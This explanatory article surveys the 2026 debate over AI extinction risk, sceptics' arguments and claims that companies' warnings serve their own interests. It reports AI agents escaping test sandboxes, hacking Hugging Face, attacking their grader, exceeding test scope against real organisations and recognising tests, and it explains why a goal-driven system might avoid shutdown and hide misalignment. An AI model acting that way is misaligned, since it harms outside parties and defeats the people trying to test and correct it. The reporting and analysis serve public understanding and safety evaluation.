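# Public and corporate scepticism about AI extinction risk, and its effect on policy

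## What the warnings claim and the ways people doubt them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. AI researchers discussed the idea for years before it reached politics. Since 2023, the heads of several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have publicly endorsed the warning. Other executives, commentators and officials reject it, and some mock it. Most poll respondents say AI worries them, but few rank it among their main political concerns.

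Existential risk includes both human extinction and a future in which people survive but can never again decide how to run the world. Most accounts of how either could happen involve loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Such an episode can be brief and do little damage. It becomes existential only if it spreads so far and lasts so long that nobody can reverse it.

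The usual argument for extinction risk rests on how AI models are trained, and does not assume that they are malicious or conscious. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they train an AI model by adjusting it over many trials towards behaviour that scores well on some measure. The measure only approximates what they want, so the model may end up pursuing something else. This mismatch is a nuisance in a weak system but more worrying in one that can plan, because almost any goal is harder to reach after a shutdown or retraining, and easier to reach with money, computers and network access. A plan that serves the wrong goal well may therefore include avoiding shutdown, hiding the mismatch and gathering resources. If the system is also better than people at hacking, persuasion or science, the engineers may discover the mismatch too late to do anything about it.

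Part of this has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the "grader" that was scoring them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. The incident is good evidence that agents can try to get a high score instead of doing the task, but much weaker evidence that people would be unable to stop them.

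Developers also lack a dependable fix. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising very capable models, wrote that existing methods can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot "robustly align" them, meaning reliably match their aims to human intentions. Marks added that the plan, to the extent there is one, is for AI systems to become good enough to align their successors better than people can align today's models.

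Many of those who take the danger seriously put the odds well below 50%. Fortune (2026) cited a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause extinction or something similarly severe. The figure was 10% when the question specified humanity losing control of advanced AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first and so cannot be more likely, which suggests that respondents were not firmly committed to these numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, has put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Someone who says that AI will probably not wipe out humanity agrees with both Hinton and the typical respondent on that point.

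### The 2023 statement

The best-known form of the warning is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a "global priority", alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Martin Hellman, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, along with professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

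The sentence gives no probability, date, mechanism or remedy, which is probably why such a varied group could agree to it. It is strong evidence that the signatories were willing to call extinction a serious risk in public, but not that they agreed on what to do. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological dangers, had published an open letter asking developers for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed that letter. Amodei now says that a pause "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

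### September 2026

By the summer of 2026 the argument inside the companies had moved from whether the danger was real to whether to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of tests and entered real computer systems. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026), but they did not ask for a slowdown. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

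Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. In a thread on X, he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to be first because nobody else would behave responsibly. He was optimistic about agreements between US companies, but said that preventing a global race might take something as costly as a temporary ban on improving the models.

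Former colleagues backed Coxon by name. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Marks added that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still owned equity in OpenAI, so he kept a financial interest in the industry.

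Coxon's announcement passed 100 million views within days, though one user can account for several views. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in its first 48 hours. Coxon was less prominent than Leike or Hinton, and his argument was not new. Lichtenberg explains the difference by the audience. By September most Americans opposed the rapid building of data centres, so the post joined an existing public quarrel with the industry. He also raises the possibility of what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen as easily with a true claim as with a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

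Four days later, on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his essay, in which he argued that developers "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. His second was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, costing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

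His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
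3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

"Pacing" in this scheme does not mean halting. The near-term disaster that Amodei describes would fall far short of extinction, although he expects the possible damage to grow from there. Other executives could therefore endorse the essay without committing to anything like Hubinger's estimate.

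Several did so the same day, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk, whose company SpaceXAI is a rival developer, replied within about an hour that "Dario is right". He had signed the 2023 pause letter, although Berkowitz says he stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m., with Hassabis saying that the details needed work but the direction was correct. In a post that Wheatley (2026) reproduces in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators on the same terms. He later explained that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

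*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia rejected a coordinated slowdown. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that more careful pacing would not adequately limit the long-term risk, because models increasingly recognise when people are testing them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a second essay that Amodei has since written, which includes proposals for legislation.

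### Three kinds of doubt

People who dismiss these warnings often make quite different claims. Some think that AI will not threaten human survival. Others think the threat is too remote or uncertain to come before other problems. Still others suspect that those who give the warnings are seeking money or influence.

Zuckerberg expresses mild doubt about the danger. Semafor reports that he was surprised that discussion of AI was "so filled with doom". In September he argued that every developer already has the incentive to train its models safely and faces "significant liability" if it does not. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has a more fundamental objection, that superintelligent machines would have no built-in desire to preserve themselves. Both arguments could be right even if Amodei, Altman and others who issue warnings are sincere.

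Doubt about priority is harder to attribute to a named person, because politicians seldom say that they accept a risk of extinction but will deal with something else first. The nearest example is the Democratic Party. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that Democrats were still putting affordability first in their campaign for Congress in September 2026, when AI ranked 22nd among voters' most important issues. A candidate can make that choice while believing everything in the 2023 statement. Researchers use "salience" to mean how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, as distinct from what they think about it.

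David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, questioned the AI companies' motives without ruling out the danger. He told Altman and Amodei that if the unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, he supported their doing so, and they needed nobody's permission. If they did not slow down, he said, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", which is when an industry, or some firms in it, shape rules to serve their own interests. Vice President JD Vance was similarly unimpressed by companies that asked for regulation, saying "if you're building Frankenstein, number one, you should stop." Both criticisms can hold even if the models are dangerous, and Vance's makes more sense in that case.

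Suspicion also comes from people who want stricter rules. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he gave the example of OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. Bores suspects the companies of not wanting regulation at all, whereas Sacks suspects them of wanting it too much. The two charges cannot both be true of the same bill, though a company could favour one law and fight another.

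Many critics combine these doubts. When the pause letter appeared in 2023, the linguist Emily Bender called it "unhinged AI hype" that helped developers sell their products, and wanted policymakers to look instead at how people use the technology to concentrate power. But Fortune (2023) noted that she agreed with some of what the letter asked for. Her objection covers the machines' abilities, the effect of the warning and the order of priorities. It includes an appeal to present harms, meaning the damage that AI already does or is said to do, such as fraud, bias, job loss and pollution. President Donald Trump's posts in September 2026 about a hoax and a "conspiracy" against AI also combined doubts about the danger with doubts about the motives of those warning of it. The word "doomer", a mostly derogatory label for someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe, combines these doubts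 too.

Evidence that answers one doubt may not answer another. Coxon forfeited his shares, which makes it harder to say that he was talking up Anthropic's value but has no bearing on whether a superhuman system would escape control. Hubinger may be sincere about his 10% estimate and still be wrong. Similarly, proof that Altman stood to profit from regulation would not show that OpenAI's models are safe.

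### What each kind of evidence can show

Public statements show what people are willing to say and the reasons they give, which may differ from what they believe. Coxon, for example, says that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Polls show how many people chose a particular answer to a particular question at the time they were asked. Experiments that randomly assign people to read different messages can show whether a message changes opinions, at least while the researchers keep measuring. Spending records show which candidates, causes and lobbyists a company or donor paid for, so they can partly test charges like the one Bores makes. Case histories can establish whether public pressure came before a decision and what reasons the decision-makers gave, but they can rarely prove that the decision would have been different without the pressure.

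## Arguments that AI will not threaten human survival

The case for extinction risk has several steps, and a sceptic needs to refute only one of them. Sceptics dispute different steps and sometimes disagree with each other. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, expects superintelligent machines eventually, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor find the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

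### Machines have no drive to dominate

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is a "category error", because AI is not a living thing that evolution has shaped to fight for survival. He described it as code that people build, own and control. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people crave dominance because their ancestors benefited from it. In their view, intelligence does not by itself produce this craving, and computers have not gone through the selection that produced it in people.

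Andreessen is probably right about where the human appetite for power comes from. But his argument also assumes that a machine without that appetite would have no reason to resist people, and that premise is much weaker. His objection works well against film plots, but the usual case for extinction risk requires only that a machine have a goal it could not achieve if it were shut down. Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. It does not fear death, but it cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point about goals in general in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*.

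LeCun's better answer is that people choose a machine's goals and can build limits into it. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers (Park Ji-eun, 2026, in the Korean report *Yann LeCun: "AI domination of humanity is science fiction"*). People disagree about how far such tuning can go. Marks, for example, does not think it is dependable.

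The rogue-agent incidents of 2026 are the closest thing to a test of these arguments. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun is not worried "at all" about extinction and has "zero concerns" about the incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test agents, and called the incidents "totally preventable".

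Some of the evidence fits his account. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' real systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the sandbox was leaky because a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the open internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

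A separate case fits LeCun's description less well. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. LeCun's description holds here only if "what they've been asked to do" means the goal without the limits on how to reach it. Russell was worried about roughly this kind of system, one that pursues the goal it is given and ignores those limits.

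The models overstepped limits while trying to complete short tasks, which does not amount to seeking power for its own sake. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. LeCun and Russell disagree about whether a far more capable system with a much longer task would persistently resist correction, and whether developers could train that out of it beforehand.

### Present methods will not get there soon

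Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, states this argument most bluntly in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026). He writes that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines, or even whether they are possible. If they are, he argues, building them will take "many, many key technical innovations" that will not come from simply scaling up large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and agents. He regards recursive self-improvement as a trope from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

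LeCun told an audience in Seoul that, outside mathematics and software, current AI reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, and that it understands the physical world too poorly to control anybody. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term", though he would not call it absurd.

LeCun's exception is large. By late 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and were writing most of the leading developers' code. Developers use software to build the next model, so the better question is how much of AI research the models can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and the tasks were too easy to establish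 an upper limit on its abilities. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

By November METR had gone somewhat further. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of automation by mid-July. This finding falls far short of showing that language models will improve themselves into superintelligence, but it makes Newport's dismissal look too quick, since outside evaluators now try to measure the process he treats as a rhetorical device.

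The sceptics' case is strong for today's models. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods without help, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

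Marcus's own claim is narrower than Newport's because it covers only the next few years and leaves open what could happen by 2040. He wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026) in answer to Coxon's television appearances. He says the claim that machines are superintelligent is not true yet but is "presumably true eventually". He also doubts that they are trying to take over the world "at present" or will be "anytime soon".

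The warnings Marcus answers are also hedged. Coxon wrote that AI *could* kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, more than half of which fall after 2030. If humanity survives to 1 January 2031, Marcus's prediction will have been correct, but that will not disprove Hubinger's estimate.

Marcus has another argument that does not depend on dates. Even if a machine were superintelligent and hostile, he argues, someone would still have to explain how it would kill everyone. He says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but he found its account of the extinction unconvincing. He thinks such writers underestimate human resilience and know very little about how war works.

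Yudkowsky usually replies with a comparison to chess, where a novice can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to say which moves will do it. The comparison assumes part of what it is meant to prove, because skill decides nearly everything in chess, while the dispute is over how far intelligence can make up for a lack of soldiers, factories and fuel. A stronger reply seems to be that a system could take control permanently without killing everyone, for instance by making itself indispensable to the economy and impossible to remove. Marcus's point about annihilation is therefore a reason to think extinction in the strict sense is less likely, but a much weaker reason to think the same of existential catastrophe in general.

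Neither Marcus nor Newport treats doubts about extinction as a reason to leave the companies alone. Marcus signed the pause letter in March 2023 but not the extinction statement two months later (CGTN, *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, 2023). In October 2026 he warned that AI would cost lives and that self-regulation would not prevent it (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026). Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", but wants somebody to intervene because he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have been reckless.

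### Technology gets safer as it matures

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a G20 event in September 2026 that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of "hypothetical, theoretical harm". He compared AI with cars, which became safer as the technology advanced (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*). LeCun said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. He added that no all-powerful AI can suddenly appear, because progress comes gradually in many separate fields.

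The history of cars and airliners supports this argument. Early models killed far more people per mile than modern ones do, and most of the improvement came from ordinary engineering: something broke, investigators worked out why, and the next design was better. Governments also played a large part. The US Congress brought in federal safety standards for cars in 1966, after decades of deaths, and aviation authorities certify an airliner before it may carry passengers. LeCun's argument therefore depends heavily on his condition about proper standards, and the jet comparison is also a reason to want something like certification for AI models.

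Learning from failure also requires survivors. Carmakers can learn from a fatal crash, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each new generation of AI models carried a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster. The chance of getting through 50 generations without one would be about 61% (0.99^50). If engineers instead halved the risk with each generation, the total risk would stay below 2% however many generations followed. Huang's argument depends on something like the second case, in which safety work reduces risk faster than greater ability adds to it. Cars are weak evidence for this, because the worst possible car crash has not become much worse in a century.

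His best defence is that small failures will probably come before large ones. Nobody is reported to have been hurt in the incidents of 2026, and people learned from them. The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, and Nvidia itself released software to contain agents. If every step towards a dangerous system produces a warning, and developers act on each one, AI may follow the same path as the car.

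This argument depends on small failures resembling a catastrophic one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that models' relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Unlike a car, a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Newport uses the comparison with cars to criticise OpenAI, likening its hacking experiments to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on the interstate in the hope that one avoids crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. Even people who agree that AI is an engineering problem can therefore disagree about whether the companies follow good engineering practice.

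### AI will spread slowly

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Kapoor set out the most fully developed sceptical position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They later stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

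They distinguish four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion follows as the technology spreads through whole sectors of the economy. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so methods can improve very quickly while the economic and social effects still take decades, as they did with earlier general-purpose technologies.

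The slow diffusion of AI gives institutions time to adapt and lets people decide, one use at a time, how much to hand over to it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them, as the main defence against catastrophe. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

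The labour market has so far looked more like their picture than rival ones. Derek Thompson (2026), a journalist who admires the essay, pointed out in May that employment and wages were still rising even among radiologists, whose jobs had recently seemed likely to be automated. He also quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI could not yet do a single job from 2022 from end to end, "not even translator or customer support associate".

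Narayanan and Kapoor's theory is incomplete as an argument about extinction. They say they are describing the "median outcome" and have not tried to quantify probabilities, but the warnings are mostly about unlikely outcomes. A person can agree that decades of gradual adoption are the likeliest future and still assign catastrophe a 5% probability, as the typical researcher did in the AI Impacts survey. To count against that figure, the theory would have to cover the worst few cases in a hundred.

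Another gap in the argument from slow adoption is that a system can be dangerous without having customers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the attack did not depend on adoption. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misaligned models less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. The constraints that slow adoption in a hospital or a bank hardly apply to a developer that runs thousands of copies of its newest model on its own research.

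In remarks published by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan said that recursive self-improvement, if it happened, would follow the usual patterns, and that safety was "amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions" without any need for a pause. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he was still "not losing sleep" over self-improvement (Narayanan, 2026). But he said the framework is correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". Many of those who warn of extinction disagree with him because they expect such a discontinuity.

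One reply, the 2026 essay *ai is not normal technology*, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's theory is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the theory is wrong. Slow adoption in hospitals and offices is good evidence for their account of how society takes up AI, but it is compatible with almost any view of what may happen inside an AI laboratory. Only developers could provide the evidence to settle the matter, by showing how much of their research the models do and whether the resulting gains in ability are speeding up.

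### Forecasts of extinction are unscientific

Huang has made this objection more often than anyone else, though his statements varied between July and October 2026. In July he told Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", and that policymakers should not let "science fiction" drive AI policy. On 20 September he told CBS that "there is a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. Hong's *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (2026) records that in the same interview Huang accepted that concerns about AI safety were legitimate, but said that the industry's dire public warnings had no grounding in science and suspected the people giving them of ulterior motives. By 22 October he no longer limited his claim to 2030. He told a conference in Berlin that warnings about the end of civilisation were "not true", "made up" and "cheap", according to The Express Tribune's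 *Nvidia boss criticises 'cheap' AI doomsday warnings* (2026).

Huang has consistently supported safety work. He has called AI safety "paramount" and wants companies to put engineering resources into it. He told CBS that the industry should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". Amodei could say the same, but the two disagree about how fast is too fast and who should decide. Huang prefers to rely on engineers and existing law.

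His most specific complaint concerned Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," he told the podcast host Ezra Klein, adding that a prediction does not become scientific because a scientist makes it. He is largely right, and Hinton agrees. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) notes that Hinton had called such estimates a "wild guess" in August, because there is too little evidence to calculate precise probabilities. There are no known cases of civilisations building superintelligence from which to calculate a failure rate. Training language models also does not make someone an expert on how societies collapse, yet Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) notes that interviewers tend to assume that the people who make the technology must know best.

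Huang's "0%" is also a forecast, and a stronger one than Hinton's, because it rules out every route to disaster, including those nobody has thought of. Taken literally, it could never be revised. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the starting probability by a measure of how well the evidence fits, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. Huang presumably meant that the chance by 2030 is too small to worry about, a reasonable view that many people who fear AI in the longer run might share. But it is an opinion, as Hinton's is, and the lack of good data undermines both a confident 10% and a confident 0%.

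In 2023, Andreessen raised a more careful form of the objection when he asked what testable hypothesis the warnings contained and what would prove them wrong. Evaluators cannot use extinction as a test, but they can check for steps towards it, such as models planning over long periods, hiding their actions or resisting shutdown. A forecast that depends on such abilities becomes less credible if they fail to appear year after year.

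Huang's company, Nvidia, has a financial interest in this debate. It supplies most of the industry's important chips and is the most valuable company in the world, and Hong observes that keeping AI at full speed helps it sell more chips. He adds that a turn towards security against rogue agents would also increase demand for chips, so Nvidia could gain from concern about the risk too. Its interest is a reason to check what Huang says, but does not make a sound argument unsound. Whether cars are a good model for AI depends on facts about cars and AI, whoever makes the comparison. The interest matters more where Huang offers no argument and asks people to rely on his judgement, as he does with his figure of "0%", because they can then assess only his reliability.

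Huang says he wants assessments based on evidence, and METR's work comes closer to that. Anthropic had judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and their best guess was that it was correct. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also wrote that the company's report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

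The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. METR's November review, on automated research, used much more private data and also found that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low.

This is reassuring about the AI models of mid-2026 and supports Marcus and LeCun against the idea that disaster was imminent, but it is much less reassuring about later models. If a model is safe mainly because it cannot yet do much harm, there is less reason for reassurance with each more capable successor. The reassurance would extend to later models only if developers could show that their training and safeguards would hold even for a model able to cause a catastrophe, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not find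 that Anthropic's report showed this. They also did not find that later models will be dangerous, which no review of the July models could have established.

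## The claim that companies warn of extinction for their own gain

Many critics share Huang's suspicion that the warnings have ulterior motives, but they disagree about what those motives are. Some think that talk of extinction advertises a powerful product. Others think it distracts from present harms, helps large developers obtain rules that would shut out smaller rivals, or serves a political campaign. Each charge leads to different predictions, so they are best checked separately.

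### Advertising and distraction

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that companies seeking enormous valuations need their products to seem enormously powerful, and that little sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. He does not accuse anyone of lying, but he thinks that, "intentional or not", the warnings help to sell the shares that OpenAI and Anthropic are considering offering.

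Newport's *Dear AI Companies* is much harsher. Criticising an Anthropic report on recursive self-improvement, he calls the practice "doom trolling". He imagines Ford publishing a glossy report which admits that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, but says Ford can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that a company that believes such warnings must stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and that one that doesn't is frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

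If the warnings are advertising, companies should issue more of them when they need investors, and should sound more alarmed in public than in private. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in a sceptical blog post titled *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that the latest wave fits the first pattern, because it came when share offerings were imminent. He grants that such fears are old and helped to motivate many of the companies' founders. The wave also came within two months of the Hugging Face attack, so its timing alone doesn't show whether the warnings were a sales pitch or a reaction to events.

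The limited evidence on private opinion points the other way. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and said that executives who try to "sound sensible" in the press express fear in private. He is only one witness. Serazio's own research also gives some reason to doubt that there is a deliberate campaign. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency, so the companies' paid advertisements mostly seem to sell convenience. This evidence is still consistent with Serazio's weaker claim that a warning can work as publicity whatever its author intended.

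Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks guessing what executives believe is a waste of time. In her view, talk of existential risk benefits them whether or not they believe it, because it lets them avoid addressing the harms AI already causes. She finds it suspicious that the chief executives spoke up in September 2026, just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. She also mentions that AI shares had fallen during the alarm. This is evidence against the theory that the warnings are advertising, but it is weak because it covers only a few days of share prices.

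Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making, argues that AI companies play up future dangers so that documented ones look small (*How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, 2026). He describes this as the reverse of what cigarette companies did. In December 1953 the heads of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research, and other industries copied them. He thinks AI companies may not have plotted their strategy, and more likely saw that the story worked and pushed ahead with it.

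Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union's AI Act. Lawmakers were negotiating it in 2023, with discrimination and deepfakes among their concerns, when the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared. That September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules that US companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says that a few months later she was pushing to weaken the Act.

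These events are less closely linked than the charge suggests. Extinction talk may have reduced support for the Act, but the EU still adopted it in 2024 with binding rules on present harms in areas such as hiring and policing. Lawmakers also added duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the 2021 draft had not contained. The Commission did not propose delaying and relaxing parts of the Act until November 2025, more than two years after the speech. The charge also relies on the assumption that worry about extinction crowds out worry about present harms, which researchers can test by experiment.

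### Regulatory capture and the election

Marc Andreessen gave the best-known version of the capture argument in a 2023 essay. He used the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers", which the economist Bruce Yandle had coined forty years earlier to describe support for bans on selling alcohol. Baptists backed the bans for moral reasons, while bootleggers, who sold drink illegally, liked them because they removed legal competition. In Andreessen's account, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and freely available models.

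The comparison does not settle whether the Baptists are right. Alcohol did real damage, but bootleggers would have profited from a ban even if it had not. The theory predicts that large developers will ask for rules that burden small rivals more than themselves, and then support such rules once lawmakers draft them.

There is some evidence for the first half of the claim. In May 2023 Altman suggested to a US Senate committee that the government license the most capable models. Licensing is a classic barrier to entry, although his proposed threshold would have spared most start-ups. The second half is harder to reconcile with Bores's account of OpenAI fighting compulsory outside audits. A company could still oppose strict state laws while hoping for a national one that it could shape, so its positions on particular bills are better evidence of what it wants than its general appeals for regulation.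 Andreessen, who makes the charge, also has a financial interest, because his firm invests in the start-ups that would have to comply.

Sacks wrote that if Amodei and Altman did not slow down, their warnings would turn out to be a bid for regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop" (psychological operation). He also suggested that Coxon's resignation had been "orchestrated", according to Emily Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

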